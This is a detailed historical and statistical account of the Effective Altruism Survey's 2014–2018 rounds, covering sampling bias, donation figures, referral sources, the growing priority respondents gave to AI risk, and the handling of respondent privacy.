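# The Effective Altruism Survey under Rethink Charity, 2015–2019

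## How the survey began, and the 2014 dispute over sampling

The Effective Altruism Survey, or EA Survey, is a recurring online questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism (EA), the effort to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. "EA" can also mean a person who takes part in that effort. The survey covers who these people are, how much they give, how they came to the movement and which causes they favour. Causes are problems to work on or fund, such as global poverty, animal welfare or existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One existential risk is AI risk, the survey's label for dangers from advanced artificial intelligence.

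In 2014 effective altruists gathered in several overlapping communities with different interests. LessWrong is a community blog about rationality. Hurford, Reese and colleagues called it the "internet headquarters of existential risk reduction" in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and had 644 members in November 2014. GiveWell evaluates charities and recommends a few, which were then mostly in global health and poverty. 80,000 Hours advises people on choosing careers that do good. The main EA Facebook group had 4,247 members, though its administrators believed many were spam accounts.

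Volunteers at .impact and Charity Science, which raised money for charities recommended by GiveWell, started the survey. Peter Hurford and Ozzie Gooen had founded .impact in the summer of 2013 because, Hurford later explained, effective altruists could easily give their money or careers but had no outlet for their spare time. *Introducing .impact* described it as a network of volunteers coordinating projects. It later moved towards paid staff, and in May 2017 it joined with Students for High-Impact Charity, which ran high school classes and clubs, to become Rethink Charity. Barnett, the executive director, announced the change in *.impact is now Rethink Charity* and kept the survey as an annual project. Rethink Charity ran the survey until handing it over to the research group Rethink Priorities.

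### The first questionnaire and its results

The 2014 questionnaire had about 40 questions, most of them multiple choice. The launch announcement, *2014 survey of effective altruists*, offered $250 to one participant and predicted that there would be few conservatives or libertarians, that more than 70% of respondents would be men, and that most donations would go to poverty charities. Tom Ash led the data collection and Hurford the analysis. They kept the jobs separate so that early results could not influence how Ash recruited participants.

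The team could not draw a random sample because there was no sampling frame, that is, no list of the world's effective altruists. It instead took a convenience sample, reaching people wherever it could find them. It posted the link on LessWrong and in most EA Facebook groups, wrote to personal contacts, and got help from Animal Charity Evaluators, the blog Slate Star Codex, local groups and several mailing lists. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent body of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, did not circulate the survey. Hurford and colleagues blamed their own poor planning and the needs of those organisations.

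The page drew 2,408 unique visitors, of whom 1,146 answered the question "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" and 813 said yes. Those 813 are the self-identified EAs, and most of the published results from 2014 onward count only people who answered yes. The filter is loose, since 11 of the 813 also said they had never heard the term "effective altruism".

Respondents could tick as many causes as they supported. Of the self-identified EAs, 579 (71%) ticked poverty, 422 metacharity (work that helps other charity go further), 411 rationality, 345 cause prioritisation and 332 (41%) AI risk. Environmentalism had 317, other existential risks 301, animals 296, politics 291 and other concerns about the far future 233. The order depends on how the options are grouped. At least one of metacharity, rationality and cause prioritisation was ticked by 616 people, more than ticked poverty,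 while 441 ticked at least one of AI risk, other existential risks and the far future.

The donation figures depend heavily on a few large donors. The 588 self-identified EAs who reported an amount gave $5.23 million in 2013. The mean was $8,905.90, but the median was $450, and one gift of $2 million made up more than a third of the total. The median was $200 among students and $940 among everyone else. Of the 362 people whose giving the team could compare with an income above $10,000, 84 gave 10% or more of their income, and the median share was 3.2%. *Effective altruism survey results*, an independent reprocessing of the raw data, produced the same median of $450 and a mean of $9,054, so the arithmetic is sound, though this doesn't show whether the sample was representative.

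When asked where they first heard of EA, 255 people (31%) named LessWrong, 119 named a friend and 82 named Giving What We Can. LessWrong also ranked first among the influences that had drawn people further into EA. Respondents were young, with a median age of 25, and three-quarters of those who stated a gender were men, in line with the forecast. A third of the self-identified EAs were vegetarian or vegan.

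### Lewis's critique

Hurford, who now uses the surname Wildeford, announced the results on 17 March 2015 in a forum post, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. Gregory Lewis, who had already given the team critical feedback, replied in the comments the same day. He thought most of the data could not be interpreted and that the survey was mainly valuable "as a cautionary example".

The critique opens with an analogy to a survey of Oxford's Christians that relies on churches to spread the word. The Catholic priest is enthusiastic and promises to mention the survey after the sermon. The Anglican vicar can't be reached, but a secretary offers a line in the next newsletter. The evangelical pastor declines. The results then indicate that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic, mainly White and Hispanic, and firmly against abortion and many forms of contraception, but they only reflect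 which church was keen to help. In 2014 LessWrong carried the survey on its main page while Giving What We Can sent no email to its members, so Lewis expected LessWrong readers to be oversampled, making up a larger share of respondents than of effective altruists overall.

More responses would not have fixed the sampling bias. A random sample of 813 people puts a figure near 40% within about 3.4 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20, and a random sample four times as large halves that margin. But the margin accounts only for random variation. If having too many LessWrong readers in the sample raised a figure by five points, the figure would still be five points too high with 3,000 responses, and the narrower margin would make it look more trustworthy. The error would disappear if the survey reached nearly everyone. Lewis understood this to have been the original plan, but asked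 when a voluntary survey had ever captured 90% of its target population.

Lewis's more damaging point was that oversampling LessWrong readers would bias the survey on the questions it set out to answer, because some of those questions concerned the very things that bring LessWrong readers together. Too many of them would skew the results on AI risk and overstate how many effective altruists live in the San Francisco Bay Area or discovered the movement through LessWrong. Oversampling some other groups would do less harm. Facebook users, for example, may be younger than other effective altruists without being much keener on animals than on poverty, so a survey of the Facebook group could misjudge age and still get causes roughly right.

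Nobody could correct for the sampling bias, because nobody knew its size. Lewis would not have been surprised by oversampling of 5 to 10%, or by a factor of three. This uncertainty limits how much people can learn from a surprising result. If someone believes that half of effective altruists are men and expects the survey to overstate the share by 15 points, a result of 90% will move their estimate to perhaps 52%, and they will attribute nearly all the rest to worse bias than expected. Lewis therefore doubted that the data were better than nothing. Hurford and colleagues had argued that the survey was probably more representative than any one person's impression of the movement, but Lewis thought that readers who failed to discount it properly might end up further from the truth than if they had relied on intuition.

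Oversampling became a bigger problem when the team abandoned its analysis plan. In September 2014, after collecting responses, the team had registered a plan for four regressions, which estimate how each of several factors relates to an outcome when the others are held fixed. The factors were where people first heard of EA, which groups had drawn them in, how many EA friends they had, their moral philosophy and where they took the survey. The outcomes were share of income donated, career path, causes supported and diet. But the questionnaire let people tick several groups and several causes, which made the regressions very hard to build, so the team reported simple totals and percentages instead. Lewis called the switch "a bit of a red flag". The team had planned to study relationships because oversampling distorts them less than it distorts totals and percentages.

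### What the team and others answered

David Moss, one of the analysts, replied that the whole project was premised on there being no sampling frame, and that the team would certainly have used one had it existed. That is a fair answer to the charge of not sampling at random, but a weaker one to Lewis's complaint about planning. Lewis noted that someone with relevant expertise had raised the sampling problem within hours of the launch, when the organisers could still have paused.

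Another participant in the discussion made a stronger defence, arguing that the survey's counts were valid as minimums even if a skewed sample made its percentages unreliable. At least 813 people were willing to call themselves effective altruists, at least 332 of them supported work on AI risk, and together they reported at least $5.23 million in donations. Lewis accepted these figures as lower bounds but found few of them surprising. The bounds depend on honest answers and no double counting. Ash reported searching for repeated names and email addresses to catch double counting, and deleting the small number of retakes.

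Lewis also named analyses that oversampling would distort less: comparing groups with each other and looking for answers that tend to go together. If LessWrong supplies three times its proper share of respondents, the movement-wide average is wrong, but the gap between LessWrong readers and animal advocates may still be accurate. *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* took this approach with a different dataset, LessWrong's own reader surveys. It found that, after controlling for age and income, people who identified as effective altruists gave more than other readers, even though the median effective altruist in the survey had given nothing. Even these comparisons are reliable only if the people who answer in each group resemble those who do not.

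Owen Cotton-Barratt objected instead to the team's use of significance tests. Hurford and colleagues had called poverty the "clear leader" among four main areas of EA work after testing whether support was exactly equal across them. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that nobody had reason to expect exact equality, so rejecting it was uninformative, and that the plain ratios were more informative. Reese agreed that the test had been unnecessary.

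### The team's own checks

Hurford and colleagues had anticipated part of the dispute and tracked each respondent's referrer, the site or person whose link led them to the survey. Three referrers supplied enough respondents to compare.

| | LessWrong | EA Facebook group | Personal contact | Marked as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 288 | 165 | 121 | |
| Men | 84.5% | 76.7% | 70.1% | yes |
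| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% | yes |
| Students | 33.0% | 53.4% | 45.2% | yes |
| Support poverty work | 65.6% | 75.8% | 71.1% | no |
| Support existential-risk work | 45.5% | 40.0% | 33.9% | yes |

From these figures the team concluded that the groups differed in demographics and diet but not in cause choice or donations, and that oversampling therefore mattered less than it had feared. The last row of the table contradicts this. Hurford and colleagues marked existential-risk support with three stars, meaning that chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times. In the text beneath, they wrote that cause choice did not differ significantly and that LessWrong respondents were no more likely than others to endorse existential risk. Earlier in the report they had written that LessWrong respondents were more likely to. According to a footnote, the tests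 covered every referral category, including those too small or too vague to show, which may explain part of the inconsistency. A standard test on just the three groups above, taking the percentages at face value, finds a difference that chance would produce about one time in twelve, which is weak evidence either way. The claim that causes did not vary by referrer was in any case too strong, because a ten-point gap in support for poverty work can be real without being statistically significant.

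The referrer labels were also imprecise. The team could not trace 228 people to a referrer, and only 45.1% of those who came through the LessWrong link said they had found the survey on LessWrong. Many people probably belonged to several communities, which would make any differences between the communities harder to detect.

As a second check, the team drew 200 names at random from the membership roster of the EA Facebook group and messaged each person, offering a chance to win $250. Twenty-eight answered. Their support for existential-risk work (39.3%) and poverty work (75.0%) was close to that of the 165 people who had come through the Facebook link, and no difference on any question was statistically significant. With 28 people, though, the margin of error on the existential-risk figure is about 18 percentage points either way, and even the gap in student status, 34.6% against 53.4%, was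 not significant. Choosing names at random also lost most of its benefit because 86% did not reply, and the group never included all effective altruists. The team conceded much of this in the report, and Moss later called the exercise largely uninformative.

Comparisons with other surveys gave mixed results. When 80,000 Hours asked its own users how they had learned of the movement, LessWrong came second, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, so LessWrong's high rank in the EA Survey was not due only to where the link was shared. But the LessWrong respondents in the 2014 EA Survey were not much like the effective altruists in LessWrong's own 2013 survey. Among non-students, the median donation was $1,000 in the EA Survey group and $50 in the LessWrong survey group.

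### How much LessWrong's share could matter

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much oversampling LessWrong could have skewed the results. LessWrong supplied about half of the respondents whose referrer the team could trace. In a hypothetical sample split equally between LessWrong and Facebook referrals, support for existential-risk work would be the average of 45.5% and 40.0%, or 42.75%. If LessWrong's true share of the movement were 20%, the corrected figure would be 0.2 × 45.5 + 0.8 × 40.0, or 41.1%, which is less than two points lower. The error equals the change in the group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.3 × 5.5. The gap is wider if personal contacts replace the Facebook group, but the fall is still only about three and a half points.

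Lewis's objection is strong for questions such as whether respondents first heard of EA through LessWrong, where the answer is nearly the same thing as the route into the survey. It is weaker for causes, at least as far as the mix of known referrers goes. Hurford and colleagues did not break the LessWrong answer down by referrer. If it held for 60% of people who came through LessWrong and 15% of everyone else, rates that would roughly reproduce the 255 in the full sample, cutting LessWrong's share from 50% to 20% would lower the figure from 37.5% to 24%.

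The calculation only reweights the people the survey reached, so it cannot correct for those it missed. Giving What We Can had 644 members, but the team found only 72 respondents who reported giving 10% or more. Some members were students on a 1% pledge and others had joined too recently to show up in 2013 donations, but Hurford and colleagues still worried that they had missed much of the membership. If the missing people made up 30% of the movement and only 15% of them supported existential-risk work, true support would be about 33%, not 41%. The calculation also assumes that the LessWrong readers who filled in a 40-question form think like those who skipped it.

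Later teams had the same problem. The 2015 organisers tried a staggered release, which *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* describes as only partial progress. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, written for the 2020 round, still reports no benchmark for reweighting the answers and relies instead on checking how much results differ between referrers.

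## The 2015 and 2017 surveys: growing acceptance of AI risk

### The 2015 round

For the second survey, in November 2015, the .impact team first posted the questionnaire only in the EA Facebook group, with strict instructions not to share it, and later sent it elsewhere. The first respondents therefore almost certainly came from that group, and the team could use them as a benchmark for people who arrived later by other routes. The two sets of respondents differed in gender and meat consumption, but *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* reported no statistically significant difference in their donations or top cause. Group members who answered may have differed from those who ignored the post, however, and the team could not use this comparison to estimate what share of the movement belonged to the Facebook group.

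The team counted 2,904 sincere responses. Self-identified EAs gave 2,352 of these, nearly three times the 813 in 2014. Poverty was the top priority for 37%, followed by prioritisation at 9.4%. LessWrong was still the most common place where respondents first heard of EA, at 20%, down from 31% the year before. Personal connections accounted for 11%, as did books, articles or blog posts. A fifth of respondents skipped the question, so about a quarter of those who answered named LessWrong.

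The team also asked whether people found the community welcoming. Of those who answered, 717 (64%) found it welcoming and 103 (9%) found it unwelcoming. When asked whether insecurity about not being "EA enough" sometimes kept them from acting or taking part, 436 (37%) said yes. Only about half of the self-identified EAs answered either question. One reader pointed out that people who felt unwelcome or insecure were less likely to take the survey, which would make their true shares higher.

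Self-identified EAs reported giving $6.77 million in 2014, but the median was $330, which alarmed several readers, who thought it poor for a movement built partly on giving. The median was misleading because of the survey's timing. The survey went out before the end of 2015, so it asked about donations in 2014, but 37% of respondents had first become involved in 2015 and another 24% during 2014. When a reader raised this, the team recalculated the median for the 467 people involved by 2013 and found it was $1,500.

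The team acknowledged that this figure is also biased. If less committed people drift away, those who remain from 2013 or earlier will be unusually generous. Neither figure is the typical donation of someone who takes up effective altruism, because the $1,500 describes people who joined early and stayed, while the $330 mixes them with people who had barely heard of EA in the year in question.

The questionnaire had no question about race. Garrett Broad criticised the omission in a talk at the Effective Animal Advocacy Symposium. A reader who heard the talk asked the team to add such a question to the next survey, given how white the movement was.

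### Reaching people in 2017

There was no survey in 2016. Hurford apologised for this, saying it was hard to be an all-volunteer team. The next survey ran from 19 April to 16 June 2017, as .impact became Rethink Charity. The team contacted more than 300 people and groups, and gave each outlet its own tracked link (McGeoch and Hurford 2017, *EA Survey 2017 Series*). Earlier respondents could take a shorter "Donations Only" version, which the team could match to their previous answers if they gave the same email address.

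The survey had 1,837 respondents. Whetstone and Hurford (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, compared this with 2,904 in 2015, a fall of 37%. When a reader asked whether EA was shrinking, one team member instead compared the 1,837 with the 2,352 self-identified EAs in 2015, a fall of 22%, and did not yet know whether it meant anything. Another thought EA might be shrinking but also suggested survey fatigue. A commenter from 80,000 Hours said it had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter, and could probably have more than doubled the number of responses by promoting it harder. Individual emails to earlier respondents produced three completed surveys.

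The mix of referrers had changed a great deal since 2014. LessWrong supplied 288 respondents that year, but its link accounted for 19 of the 856 people in the team's 2017 referrer analysis. One reader suspected that the blog Slate Star Codex now had too large a share. The team shared the suspicion but had no data to correct for it.

McGeoch and Hurford checked whether the EA Survey respondents who came from Slate Star Codex were typical of effective altruists on that site. The blog had surveyed 5,500 of its readers two months earlier, and many more effective altruists answered that survey than came to the EA Survey from the blog. The two groups matched on many demographics, though the EA Survey's group was more consequentialist (inclined to judge actions by their results), donated slightly more and earned slightly less. McGeoch and Hurford concluded that they had probably captured the blog's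 survey-taking effective altruists adequately. However, the comparison does not show whether respondents from the blog should make up 5% or 25% of the sample.

The 2017 referrer groups differed in demographics and in the causes they favoured, but not in donations or income. The 2015 team had found no significant difference on causes. The 2017 result supports Lewis's 2014 warning that the choice of outlets could skew the figures on causes.

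### Who answered, what they gave and how they arrived

Of the 1,080 people who answered the question on gender, 70.1% were men, down from 73% in 2015. The median age was 27, and 63.4% lived in the United States or Britain. The share calling themselves atheist, agnostic or non-religious fell from 87% to about 80%. Gertsch and Barnett (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, found that 64.8% of those who answered a question on politics leaned left and 8.7% were libertarian.

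This time the survey asked about race. Among the 1,069 people who answered, 88.9% identified as white, 7.0% as Asian, 3.3% as Hispanic and 0.7% as black. The post also listed 621 people as preferring not to answer, but the team later explained that 554 of them had taken the donations-only version, which didn't include the question. One reader thought that people who chose the short version had probably been involved for longer, so the demographic results left out many veterans, which made comparisons with earlier rounds less reliable.

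Reported donations came to more than $6.6 million for 2015 and $9.8 million for 2016. In 2016, as in 2014, one donor had a large effect on the total, giving about $1.93 million, a fifth of the sum. *EA Survey 2017 Series* (Thomas, 2017) reported a median donation of $250 for 2015 and $655 for 2016. For 2016, the median was $154 among students and $1,538 among everyone else. People with incomes above $10,000 gave a median of 4.28% of their income. Some respondents were "earning to give", which means taking or planning to take well-paid work to donate. Among the non-students in this group, those who thought it better to act now gave a median of $4,510, and those who preferred to invest and act later gave a median of $712.

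The late-joiner problem also recurred. By one reader's count, 35% of respondents had become involved only in 2016 or 2017, so they were not yet effective altruists in 2015, the first of the two years the survey asked about. Among people who had joined by 2014, median donations were $1,280 for 2015 and $1,500 for 2016. Early joiners in the previous survey also had a median of $1,500, so newcomers explain much of why the headline medians were low in both surveys.

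Personal contact was the most common way people had first heard of EA, followed by LessWrong, other books, articles or blog posts, Slate Star Codex and 80,000 Hours. GiveWell did the most to get people more involved. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, also sorted the first contacts by the year people joined. LessWrong was among the top three for every year from 2009 to 2015 but fell out of the top five for 2016. The survey may well understate LessWrong's overall importance, because so few respondents reached the survey through the site. The decline is harder to attribute to how the survey was distributed, because early and late joiners answered the same survey.

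Mulcahy and colleagues also checked their survey against answers from the EA Facebook group, where everyone who joins has to say how they heard of EA. The moderators collected 100 of these answers in late 2017, and the survey team compared them with those of 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017. Among the survey respondents, 19% named personal contact, 10% named 80,000 Hours, 7% the book *Doing Good Better* and 6% a TED talk. The two sets of answers matched closely, even though the Facebook question was compulsory and the survey was voluntary. The check covers only recent members of one group, but it is better evidence than the team had for most of its results.

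### Causes in 2017 and the wrong graph

Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale from "the top priority" to deserving no EA resources. Poverty was the top priority for 601 respondents, about 41% of those who answered, compared with about 19% for cause prioritisation and about 16% for AI risk. The share who wanted no resources to go to AI risk had dropped from about 16% in earlier rounds to about 6%, a bigger change than at the top of the scale.

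A different mix of respondents probably contributed to that drop but is unlikely to account for all of it. Even if 30% of the sample had shifted from one kind of respondent to another, the two kinds would have had to differ by 33 points to produce a ten-point fall, which is a very large gap for a view that only 16% of the earlier sample held.

Support for prioritizing AI risk varied by place and age. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 62.7% of respondents rated it a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. But the Bay Area made up only 3.7% of the sample, so even if its true share were three times as large, overall support would rise by little more than one point. Gertsch and Barnett also found that 53.1% of respondents below the median age rated AI risk highly, compared with 37.9% of those above it.

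Readers complained that the vertical axis on one of the graphs in the post on causes did not start at zero, which exaggerated the differences. The team replaced the graphs the next day, 2 September 2017, but in its haste put the chart of near-top ratings where the chart of top ratings belonged. Another reader then noticed that the graph did not match the text. For example, the graph appeared to show about 500 people putting cause prioritisation first, while the figure in the text was 19%.

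That reader's larger objection was that AI risk and the other far-future causes together seemed to have about 800 top ratings, against 600 for poverty. Since the team had combined health, education and economic programmes under poverty, the reader thought it at least as reasonable to combine the far-future causes and conclude that most effective altruists put the long-run future first. The correct numbers were 237 for AI risk and 150 for the other far-future causes. That makes 387, counting twice anyone who gave both the top rating, against 601 for poverty. The reader accepted that the emphasis on poverty was justified. The team posted the correct graph on 5 September and reworded a passage that had called AI risk, rather than the Bay Area, the outlier.

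The mistake reversed the main finding for only a few days, but it was fair to ask whether the far-future causes should be grouped. Poverty received 364 more top ratings than AI risk alone. It led the two far-future causes combined by at least 214, and by more if some people gave both the top rating. The 2019 survey avoided the problem with a forced-choice question that made people pick among broad causes.

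### The matched respondents

To see whether individuals had changed their minds, which totals from different rounds cannot show, Hurford and Barnett (2017) looked for people who had taken both surveys. They matched respondents by scrambled email addresses, which kept the answers anonymous, and found 184. (Thomas gave 180 in a footnote, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if the total is 184.) Hurford and Barnett defined each cause's net shift as the number of these people who had moved it into the top or near-top ratings since 2015, minus the number who had moved it out.

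AI risk gained 29, the most of any cause. Other far-future causes gained 14, while poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13. Animal welfare also gained, contrary to a suggestion that effective altruists lose interest in it over time.

Some of this movement must be noise, since people who waver between two points on a scale may choose a different one two years later. To show how much noise could explain, a sign test ignores everyone who gave the same answer both times and treats each person who moved as a coin toss, equally likely to go up or down. The table converts Hurford and Barnett's percentages into numbers of people and gives the probability that fair coins would split at least as unevenly, in either direction.

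| | Moved towards | Moved away | Net | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, top or near-top | 36 | 7 | +29 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| Poverty, top or near-top | 9 | 17 | −8 | about 1 in 6 |
| AI risk, top only | 24 | 13 | +11 | about 1 in 10 |
| Poverty, top only | 11 | 35 | −24 | about 1 in 1,900 |

The share of respondents giving AI risk one of the top two ratings rose by far more than chance would explain, even after allowing for the ten or so causes on the list. The fall in poverty's share could be due to chance, although Hurford and Barnett listed it among their main findings. For the top rating alone, poverty's share clearly fell, while the rise for AI risk could be due to chance.

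Of the 35 people who stopped rating poverty as the top priority, at most 17 can have dropped it below near-top, so at least 18 moved it down only one step. Of the 36 who came to prioritize AI risk, at least 12 rated it near-top rather than top. Many of these respondents still cared about poverty but no longer put it first, and they had started to take AI risk seriously.

For politics and the rest of the far future, the net figures alone don't show whether the changes were statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a net loss of 13 is significant only if 37 or fewer people moved, and a net gain of 14 only if 44 or fewer did.

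The short version of the 2017 survey collected little besides income and donations. If some of the 184 took that version, and the analysis treated their missing ratings as low ones, they would count as having moved away from whatever they favoured in 2015. That could exaggerate the fall in poverty's top ratings, since poverty had the most in 2015. The same error would lower AI risk's ratings, so it cannot explain that cause's gain.

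### Changed minds, different newcomers or departures

Hurford and Barnett wanted to test a common story that people join the movement because of global poverty and come to prioritise AI risk as they learn more. The matched answers support part of this story, but a comparison of veterans and newcomers is harder to interpret. In the 2017 sample, people who had learned of EA by 2013 split roughly evenly on whether AI risk was a top or near-top priority, and later arrivals were less favourable. The veterans were also much less likely to rate poverty highly, though most still did. The difference on poverty held whichever year from 2011 to 2015 the team used to separate the two groups.

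In the 2015 survey, newcomers had been less keen on poverty as a cause than veterans were. By 2017 the gap had reversed, which complicates the natural conclusion that newcomers gradually adopt veterans' priorities. Either veterans had cooled on poverty or the latest recruits were especially keen on it, and Hurford and Barnett conceded that the data did not clearly separate the two explanations.

Veterans may also have favoured AI risk as a cause from the start. Many found the movement through LessWrong, where the subject was popular, while most 2016 recruits came by other routes. Age does not explain the veterans' greater support, because younger respondents were more supportive and veterans are presumably older on average. So the gap between veterans and newcomers is weak evidence that time in the movement changes people's priorities.

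Comparing only people who took both surveys avoids this problem, since new recruits cannot alter their answers. Thirty-six of the matched respondents rated AI risk higher in 2017 than in 2015. But the comparison leaves out people who stopped taking the survey. Only about 16% of the self-identified EAs who gave an email address in 2015 gave the same one in 2017, so about five people were missing for each one matched. Some had changed their address or skipped the survey, but others had presumably lost interest in effective altruism, perhaps because they disliked its growing attention to AI.

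The missing people number roughly 970. A net shift away from AI risk of just 3% of them, or 29 people, would have cancelled the entire gain among the 184. Their absence matters less for estimating what active effective altruists believed in 2017, because people who had left were no longer active. It matters a great deal for Hurford and Barnett's suggestion that more exposure to EA makes a person more inclined to support work on AI risk. If sceptics tend to leave, following only those who stay will exaggerate the effect of exposure.

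Opinion about AI may also have been changing outside the movement, so the 184 might have warmed to the subject even without two more years of effective altruism. A complete follow-up would not have ruled this out. To separate the two influences, the team would have needed to ask similar people who had never joined the same questions in both years.

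## The 2018 survey: differences between core and casual members

The matched answers from 2015 and 2017 came from only 184 people. In 2018 the team had a much larger sample and used it to compare deeply involved members of the movement with casual ones. Rethink Charity still ran the survey, while researchers at Rethink Priorities did much of the analysis.

### Reaching 3,537 people

The survey ran from 23 April to 25 May 2018. The team moved it from LimeSurvey to SurveyMonkey, which saved formatting time, and dropped the donations-only version. Whetstone and Hurford explained in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* that they lost too much information by offering the short form, and that collecting donation data had long stopped being the survey's main purpose.

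The team also added a separate, fully anonymous "Community Survey" on community health, including sexual harassment and assault. Readers criticised it as soon as *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey!* (Tee, 2018) announced the launch. One objected that researchers normally ask about specific acts, because people disagree about what counts as harassment and many do not apply the word to their own experience. Others had not noticed the link. A few days later, about 10% of main-survey respondents had also taken the anonymous one. People who find and complete an optional form on this subject may differ greatly from those who don't, so the survey could not give a reliable rate of harassment.

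Whetstone and Hurford compared the survey's 3,537 respondents with 1,837 in 2017, but the 2018 figure includes people who did not call themselves effective altruists. After cleaning the data and removing those people, the team had 2,607 self-identified EAs, about 42% more than in 2017 and 11% more than in 2015. (A few of the posts use slightly different totals.) The movement is unlikely to have shrunk by a fifth in two years and then grown by two-fifths in one, so the 2017 dip probably had more to do with the survey than with the size of the movement.

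Tracked links showed where the 3,537 had come from:

| Link | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter | 1,228 | 34.7% |
| EA Forum, the movement's discussion site | 441 | 12.5% |
| Link for sharing with friends | 426 | 12.0% |
| 80,000 Hours | 223 | 6.3% |
| Optimal Memes, a Facebook group | 193 | 5.5% |
| Email to past survey takers | 192 | 5.4% |
| Slate Star Codex | 143 | 4.0% |
| EA Facebook group | 141 | 4.0% |
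| Local EA groups on Facebook | 114 | 3.2% |
| Alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality | 101 | 2.9% |
| LessWrong | 22 | 0.6% |
| Twelve other links | 313 | 8.8% |

LessWrong supplied about half of the traceable respondents in 2014, 2.2% in 2017, and 1.2% in 2018, even with a separate link that year for Bay Area LessWrong readers. The newsletter supplied more than a third in 2018, but Whetstone and Hurford gave no newsletter count for 2017, so the change from 2017 is unknown. Emails to past respondents produced 192 completed surveys, up from three in 2017.

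A newsletter for the whole movement is a less skewed source of respondents than a site about rationality. But subscribing to a newsletter takes little commitment, and Rethink Priorities noted that many respondents seemed to be new or barely involved with the main EA groups. The balance between core and casual members therefore became the main uncertainty in the 2018 results.

### The withdrawn raw data

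Tee had promised to anonymise the results and make them available to the community. The team published the individual responses online, then took the file down after members raised concerns about privacy. Removing names does not always make people anonymous in a small movement. For example, the demographics post in the *EA Survey 2018 Series* listed six respondents in Bristol and seven in Baltimore, and a city combined with a birth year could easily identify one of them.

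The team later re-released the file without cities, birth years or free-text answers. It also censored countries, replaced ages with ranges, and removed people who had refused every request to share their details. Because the terms of sharing had been ambiguous, the team let anyone ask to have their data removed from any year's survey and promised a clearer opt-out for 2019.

These changes made it harder for others to check the results, as one outsider had done with the 2014 donation figures. By 2020 the team had stopped releasing individual responses. In the comments on *Please take the 2020 EA Survey*, a team member explained that the anonymised file took time to prepare and that some people might avoid the survey for fear of being identified. The file also obscured too much for anyone to replicate many of the analyses.

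### Who answered

The demographics had changed little. The median age was 28, up from 27. Men made up 67% of respondents and women 29%. About 80% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, 61% placed themselves on the political left, and 39% were vegetarian or vegan. The United States accounted for 36% of respondents and Britain for 16%.

The share identifying as white appeared to fall from 89% to 78%, but no other group grew noticeably. Because the listed groups add up to only 90%, at least a tenth of the sample named none of them. Among those who did name a group, at least 87% were white, so most of the apparent change came from people declining to answer.

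In *EA Survey 2018*, Dullaghan found that most respondents considered the movement welcoming, and that newer members rated it as more welcoming than long-time members did. As in 2015, people who felt unwelcome were probably less likely to answer. That bias should be strongest among long-time members, who have had the most time to leave, which makes their lower ratings more notable.

### Splitting the vote on the long-term future

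Global poverty was again the most common top priority among respondents. But the questionnaire listed it as a single option, while listing AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks separately. Supporters of reducing existential risk could therefore divide their votes among four options, each of which would look less popular than reducing existential risk as a whole.

The size of the problem depends on how the votes are combined. One reader added up the published percentages and got 28% for catastrophic risks, 27% for poverty, 27% for meta causes such as cause prioritisation, and 10% for animal welfare. Counting climate change, at 13%, as a catastrophic risk would have raised that category to 41%, far ahead of the others. Another reader saw climate change as mainly a problem for the world's poor, which would have added its votes to poverty instead.

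Adding the percentages for the four long-term causes also counts some people more than once. The form asked people to choose one top priority but let them choose more, and 403 people (16%) did. Someone who chose both AI risk and biosecurity counts twice in the 28% total. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* instead counted each person once if they had chosen at least one of the four causes. By that method, poverty still had a sizeable lead, though a much smaller one than over AI risk alone.

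Counting only top priorities also leaves out most of what people said and makes the movement look more divided than it was. On the full five-point scale, 65% of respondents rated poverty as a top or near-top priority. Most other causes got between 31% and 48%, but nuclear security and mental health got 22% each. At least half of respondents wanted significant resources for every cause on the list.

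### Core and casual members

The team looked separately at the 523 respondents who belonged to the EA Forum, a fifth of the sample, because they were likely to be well informed about the movement's debates. Forum members were much less likely than others to put poverty first, and more likely to choose AI risk, cause prioritisation or meta charity. Climate change was the third most popular top priority overall but among the least popular with Forum members.

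The team had heard that the Forum had roughly 500 active members. If most of the 523 were active, the survey reached a large share of them, and the results for this group are probably more reliable than those for effective altruists in general. But the Forum had far more inactive members, and the 523 may have included some of them.

More than half the sample belonged to the much larger EA Facebook group, whose members differed from non-members in the same direction as Forum members did. LessWrong members were also more likely than non-members to put AI first. Average ratings for AI risk were highest among the 165 people who belonged to both LessWrong and the Forum and lowest among the 1,694 who belonged to neither. The order was reversed for poverty.

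The team then sorted respondents into seven clusters by the groups they belonged to. Poverty was the most common top priority in the four less involved clusters. AI risk was the most common in the other three, which were the two most engaged clusters, with 18% of respondents between them, and one made up mainly of LessWrong members with few other ties to the movement. Support for climate change as a cause was highest in the largest cluster, which had 709 people who belonged to none of the groups, apart from some who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge.

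People who did not call themselves effective altruists differed even more from core members. Whetstone (2018), in *EA Survey Series 2018*, compared 2,582 "identifiers" with 302 "subscribers", who broadly agreed with the ideas but said they could not be described as EAs. AI risk was the top priority for 16% of identifiers and 9% of subscribers, while climate change was the top priority for 13% of identifiers and 19% of subscribers. More than half of the subscribers belonged to no EA group. Excluding subscribers made little difference because there were so few of them. Including them would have lowered the share whose top priority was AI risk from 16% to about 15%.

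Men and women differed more. AI risk was the top priority for 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women, and climate change for 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women. Poverty was the most common top priority for both. Reweighting the answers to count men and women equally would lower AI risk's share by less than three percentage points, because women already made up 30% of the two groups combined.

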